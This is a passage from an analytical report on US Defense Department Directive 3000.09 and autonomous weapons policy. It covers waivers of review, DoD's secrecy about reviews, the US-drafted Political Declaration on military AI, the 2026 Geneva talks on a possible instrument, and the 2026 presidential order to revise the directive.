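DoD also removed the words that had kept legal review outside the waiver. On its face, the new text let the Deputy Secretary waive the reviewers' duty to check that a legal review had taken place. The waiver did not cover the rest of the directive. The testing rules stayed in force, and a separate paragraph still required the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. But under a waiver, the reviewers would not have to confirm that the testing or legal review had been done.

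Congress has since enacted a section on the notification of waivers under the directive, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. According to AGORA's summary, the section also adds provisions on legal reviews to the previous year's defence act.

### What DoD has disclosed about reviews

DoD officials said in 2019 and again in 2022 that nobody had used the review process, but the department's answers changed in 2023. At the January briefing for campaigners, the unnamed official would not comment on individual weapons, and said only that DoD was constantly discussing which ones might fall under the directive. Kahn found no evidence by March that any weapon had gone through the process. In August, an unnamed senior DoD expert on autonomy told a reporter, "We have started that process", but added that the details were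 classified. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported this remark in October, and also that a Pentagon spokesperson had repeatedly refused to say whether any weapon had been reviewed.

The August remark is the best public evidence that DoD has used the review, but it is weak evidence because the expert may have meant either a formal request to the three officials or only early discussions in the working group. We found no public record of a specific weapon passing or failing the review, or receiving a waiver.

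DoD gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for its silence. It has good reason to keep a particular weapon secret, since describing how the weapon selects targets could help an enemy fool it. That reasoning applies less to a count of reviews and waivers, which DoD had in effect provided when the count was zero. A count of one or two might still help an adversary guess which programme was involved, but that risk would shrink as the number grew.

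### Did the revision make autonomous weapons easier to build?

Supporters and critics of the directive largely agree that the 2023 revision made the review process clearer. Scharre said that the new text supplied the mechanics that the old one lacked. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would now know which criteria they had to meet.

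Kahn and Horowitz see this mostly as an advantage, because clear rules are harder to overlook and give programme staff less reason to avoid autonomy. Kahn thinks outright bans risk missing the most common military uses of autonomy and leaving loopholes for states that want to build the weapons anyway. Horowitz argues that the review places no undue burden on the services, because they should be able to show that any weapon works and that troops can use it lawfully.

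Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, telling Breaking Defense, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, wanted DoD to limit waivers, be open about its reviews and make clear who decides whether a weapon needs one. It also objected that the policy covered only DoD and did nothing to stop the weapons from spreading through foreign sales. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and noted that more than 70 countries saw a need for a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions.

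Human Rights Watch did welcome the new geographic limit on attacks. It also accepted that the rule on modified weapons could address an old complaint about armed drones, which had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

The revision added conditions for approval and made programmes account for weapons that might previously have escaped review, so the directive's supporters can fairly reject the charge that the new text is simply looser. They are less convincing on secrecy. Horowitz says that review should give troops more confidence in these weapons and that the directive is a model for other countries. But neither outsiders nor foreign governments can judge how well the model works if DoD won't say whether it has ever refused a weapon.

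But a more open process alone would not satisfy Human Rights Watch. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and says this does not mean never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch replied that never engaging may be the right answer for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control.

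## The international declaration and the 2026 order to review the directive

Steene's best-documented work on autonomous weapons is diplomatic. He was a member of the US delegation to the Geneva expert group in 2018 and one of the delegation's two alternate heads in 2019. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms. The group decides by consensus, so a few countries can hold up a proposal that most others support.

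The United States has used that leverage against a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that the law of war already covers them, as it covers every other weapon. Commanders may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a lawful target, whether a person or a computer does the aiming. On this view, countries mainly need practice in applying the law, which they can get by sharing what they know about legal reviews, testing and training. The American objections to "meaningful human control" in 2018 are part of the same argument, because governments would find it hard to correct a treaty once its definitions were out of date.

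The weakness of this approach is that each government judges its own compliance, and DoD doesn't disclose the results of its reviews.

### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration applies the same approach to military AI as a whole. Governments unveiled the US-drafted text on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague, a few weeks after DoD reissued the directive. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Less than two weeks later, Steene and Jenks noted that the number had grown.

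The commentary Steene wrote with Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the Army's top lawyer on the law of war, is the longest public text found under Steene's name. Of the two, only Steene had helped develop the declaration. Because they wrote the commentary together, any given sentence in it may not be Steene's own.

Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration's term "military AI capabilities" covers software for payroll, recruitment, intelligence and advice to commanders, as well as autonomous weapons. This breadth explains some odd-looking wording. For instance, states should minimise only "unintended" bias, because an army short of air-defence officers might deliberately set its promotion software to favour them.

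The declaration's link to Directive 3000.09 is paragraph C, under which senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks say this calls for more than general supervision of a defence ministry, and cite the directive's two senior reviews as an example. But the two overlap only partly. Whether a weapon needs senior review under the directive depends on how it selects targets and what it attacks, even if it uses no AI. Paragraph C depends on the consequences, so it could also cover software that recommends targets to a person, which the directive does not send to senior review. But the declaration doesn't define "high-consequence" or require that the senior officials have the power to refuse.

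Paragraph C also doesn't cover the use of a system once it is in service, for which Steene and Jenks point to paragraphs B, E and G. Under paragraph B, states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. Under paragraph E, the relevant people at each stage, from engineers to operators, should exercise "appropriate care". The commentary explains this phrase by quoting DoD's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, under which staff should consider risks from the start of a project and reduce them while still developing AI at the pace the national defence strategy needs.

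Under paragraph G, anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained to understand its limits well enough to make "context-informed judgments". Steene and Jenks expect this understanding to reduce automation bias, or over-trust in machines. That is plausible for a targeting officer with ten minutes to question a recommendation, but much less so for an operator with only a few seconds to object.

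The commentary proposes more rigorous testing for systems whose failure could do more harm. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, the military should also monitor it to check that its safety features still work. Paragraph H's call for "explicit, well-defined uses" supports such testing, because testers can check a drone designed to find ships in open water much more thoroughly than one meant to find "threats" anywhere.

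Paragraph J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, but it does not require an off switch in every weapon. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic monitoring and self-destruct equipment on space rockets, a field close to Steene's earlier work on launch policy. This equipment is safer than a manual button because it reacts faster than a person could. By the same logic, a missile with no radio link might satisfy paragraph J with a timer that disarms it, even though nobody could recall it.

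### What the endorsing states did not promise

The declaration is not legally binding, and Steene and Jenks repeat that it neither adds to nor changes any state's duties under international law. It doesn't ban any weapon or require a person to approve an attack, and it doesn't include the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The closest phrases are "context-informed judgments" in paragraph G and an introductory reference to "a responsible human chain of command and control".

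Endorsing states made a political commitment to carry out the measures, meet again and release "appropriate information" about what they had done. But each state decides what is appropriate to release, and no outside body checks. Under paragraph F, defence staff should be able to audit AI systems, and the commentary makes clear that this means only a country's own staff.

A government could therefore endorse the declaration, test carefully, train its operators and still field a weapon that selects people as targets. Supporters of a treaty object most to this. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that machines should never decide who lives and dies on a battlefield (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology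 and that delaying a binding agreement endangered civilians (Blick, 2026, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre*).

The declaration's greatest strength is its speed, having gained 32 endorsements within nine months of its launch. It also gives small defence ministries with no policy of their own a usable list of measures. It is worth having even if a treaty follows, but it is a poor substitute for one because it will most help governments that already wanted to be careful.

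### The Geneva talks in 2026

When the expert group met on 4 September 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia was raising doubts that countries would agree on international rules, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The matter then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. There, the convention's 128 member states had to decide whether to start negotiating a legally binding agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this with the familiar argument that existing humanitarian law was enough.

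Most countries disagreed with them, though the counts vary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's halfway point. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the campaign counts 130 countries in support worldwide and about a dozen opposed. Because 130 exceeds the convention's membership, that figure must include countries that had no vote at the conference.

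The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired them, announced that states had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to Times of Suriname's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*. Thöni said some countries had refused the word "negotiate" and then accepted "elaborate". The agreement doesn't commit anyone to a binding result.

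Reactions to the mandate depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward in a press release reposted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

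Thöni said that the next round must work out which weapons humanitarian law may prohibit and which ones states could only regulate. Prohibitions in the first category might add almost nothing to existing law, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. The United States could agree to say so in writing without giving up much. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a much broader ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

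A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change more for DoD than a ban on unpredictable ones. The directive's testing rules already aim to keep out weapons that behave unpredictably, so the argument over that ban would be about how much predictability is enough. The 2023 text requires senior review of weapons that target people but leaves DoD free to approve them.

None of the reports found on the 2026 meetings mention Steene, and whether he still worked on them is unknown.

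### The order to rewrite the directive

American diplomats had long presented national policy as the alternative to a treaty, and Steene and Jenks had presented the directive as a model of senior oversight. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year from then on. The order is part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise", which also directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

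The annual reviews may matter more in the long run than the deadline. They should keep the directive from falling out of date, as the 2012 text did under the ten-year rule. But a weapon can spend years between its first and second senior approvals, and the rules might change several times in that period. Programme staff who were already unsure of the policy would have to keep relearning it, and companies would be designing weapons to a standard that might not last.

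Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to question the "compressed" timetable. He asked what analysis DoD had done of the risks to American troops. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new DoD body, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and how an updated directive would guard against bad targeting advice from AI. Gallego requested answers by 26 June. No public reply has been found.

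Gallego's argument is mostly about military risk. A weapon that DoD fields too quickly might fire on American or allied forces, or kill civilians in a country that hosts US bases. The host government might then close the bases or its airspace. An enemy could try to fool the weapon into causing such an incident, and so push US forces out of a country without attacking them. This is a shrewd objection to put to an administration that wants speed, because it doesn't depend on the campaigners' moral views. It also concerns issues the 2023 text addresses directly, such as limits on where a weapon may attack and resistance to enemy interference.

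The senator was asking about the study of how new rules would work with weapons still in development. Ninety days is a short time for that study, though it is enough to edit a 24-page document.

Other members of Congress were also working on the subject. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote. Committee approval does not make the rules law, but a statute would be harder to undo than the directive.

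### Why the definitions matter

On 24 July, halfway through the 90 days, Tan argued in the online journal Just Security that the directive's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. Tan started from the premise that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that DoD's push to put AI into weapons has exposed this lack of agreement.

The press coverage from Geneva supports this. One Swiss report described the weapons at issue as able to kill without a human giving the final order to fire, a description that might include the Navy's Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Reuters wrote of weapons that identify and engage targets "with varying degrees of autonomy", which could include many ordinary homing missiles. Governments that agreed to ban or regulate "autonomous weapons" without defining the term would not know which weapons their agreement covered.

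Which weapons need senior review also depends on the directive's definitions. If DoD widened "specific target group" to include models of equipment, the hypothetical Army drone that hunts one model of rocket launcher would become semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even if the approving officials, the criteria and the phrase about human judgment all stayed the same. Anyone reading a new version should therefore check the glossary as closely as the section on reviews.

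### Whether a new text exists

No news report found from between the September deadline and early December 2026 describes a new version of the directive. DoD may have missed the deadline or finished the work without publicizing it. The 2023 version is the latest one known to the public, but it may no longer be current policy. It is also unclear whether senior review and the human judgment standard have changed.

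DoD has meanwhile continued to reorganise its forces around these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and that an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability. The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, so under that text the new command would need the same senior approvals as the rest of DoD.
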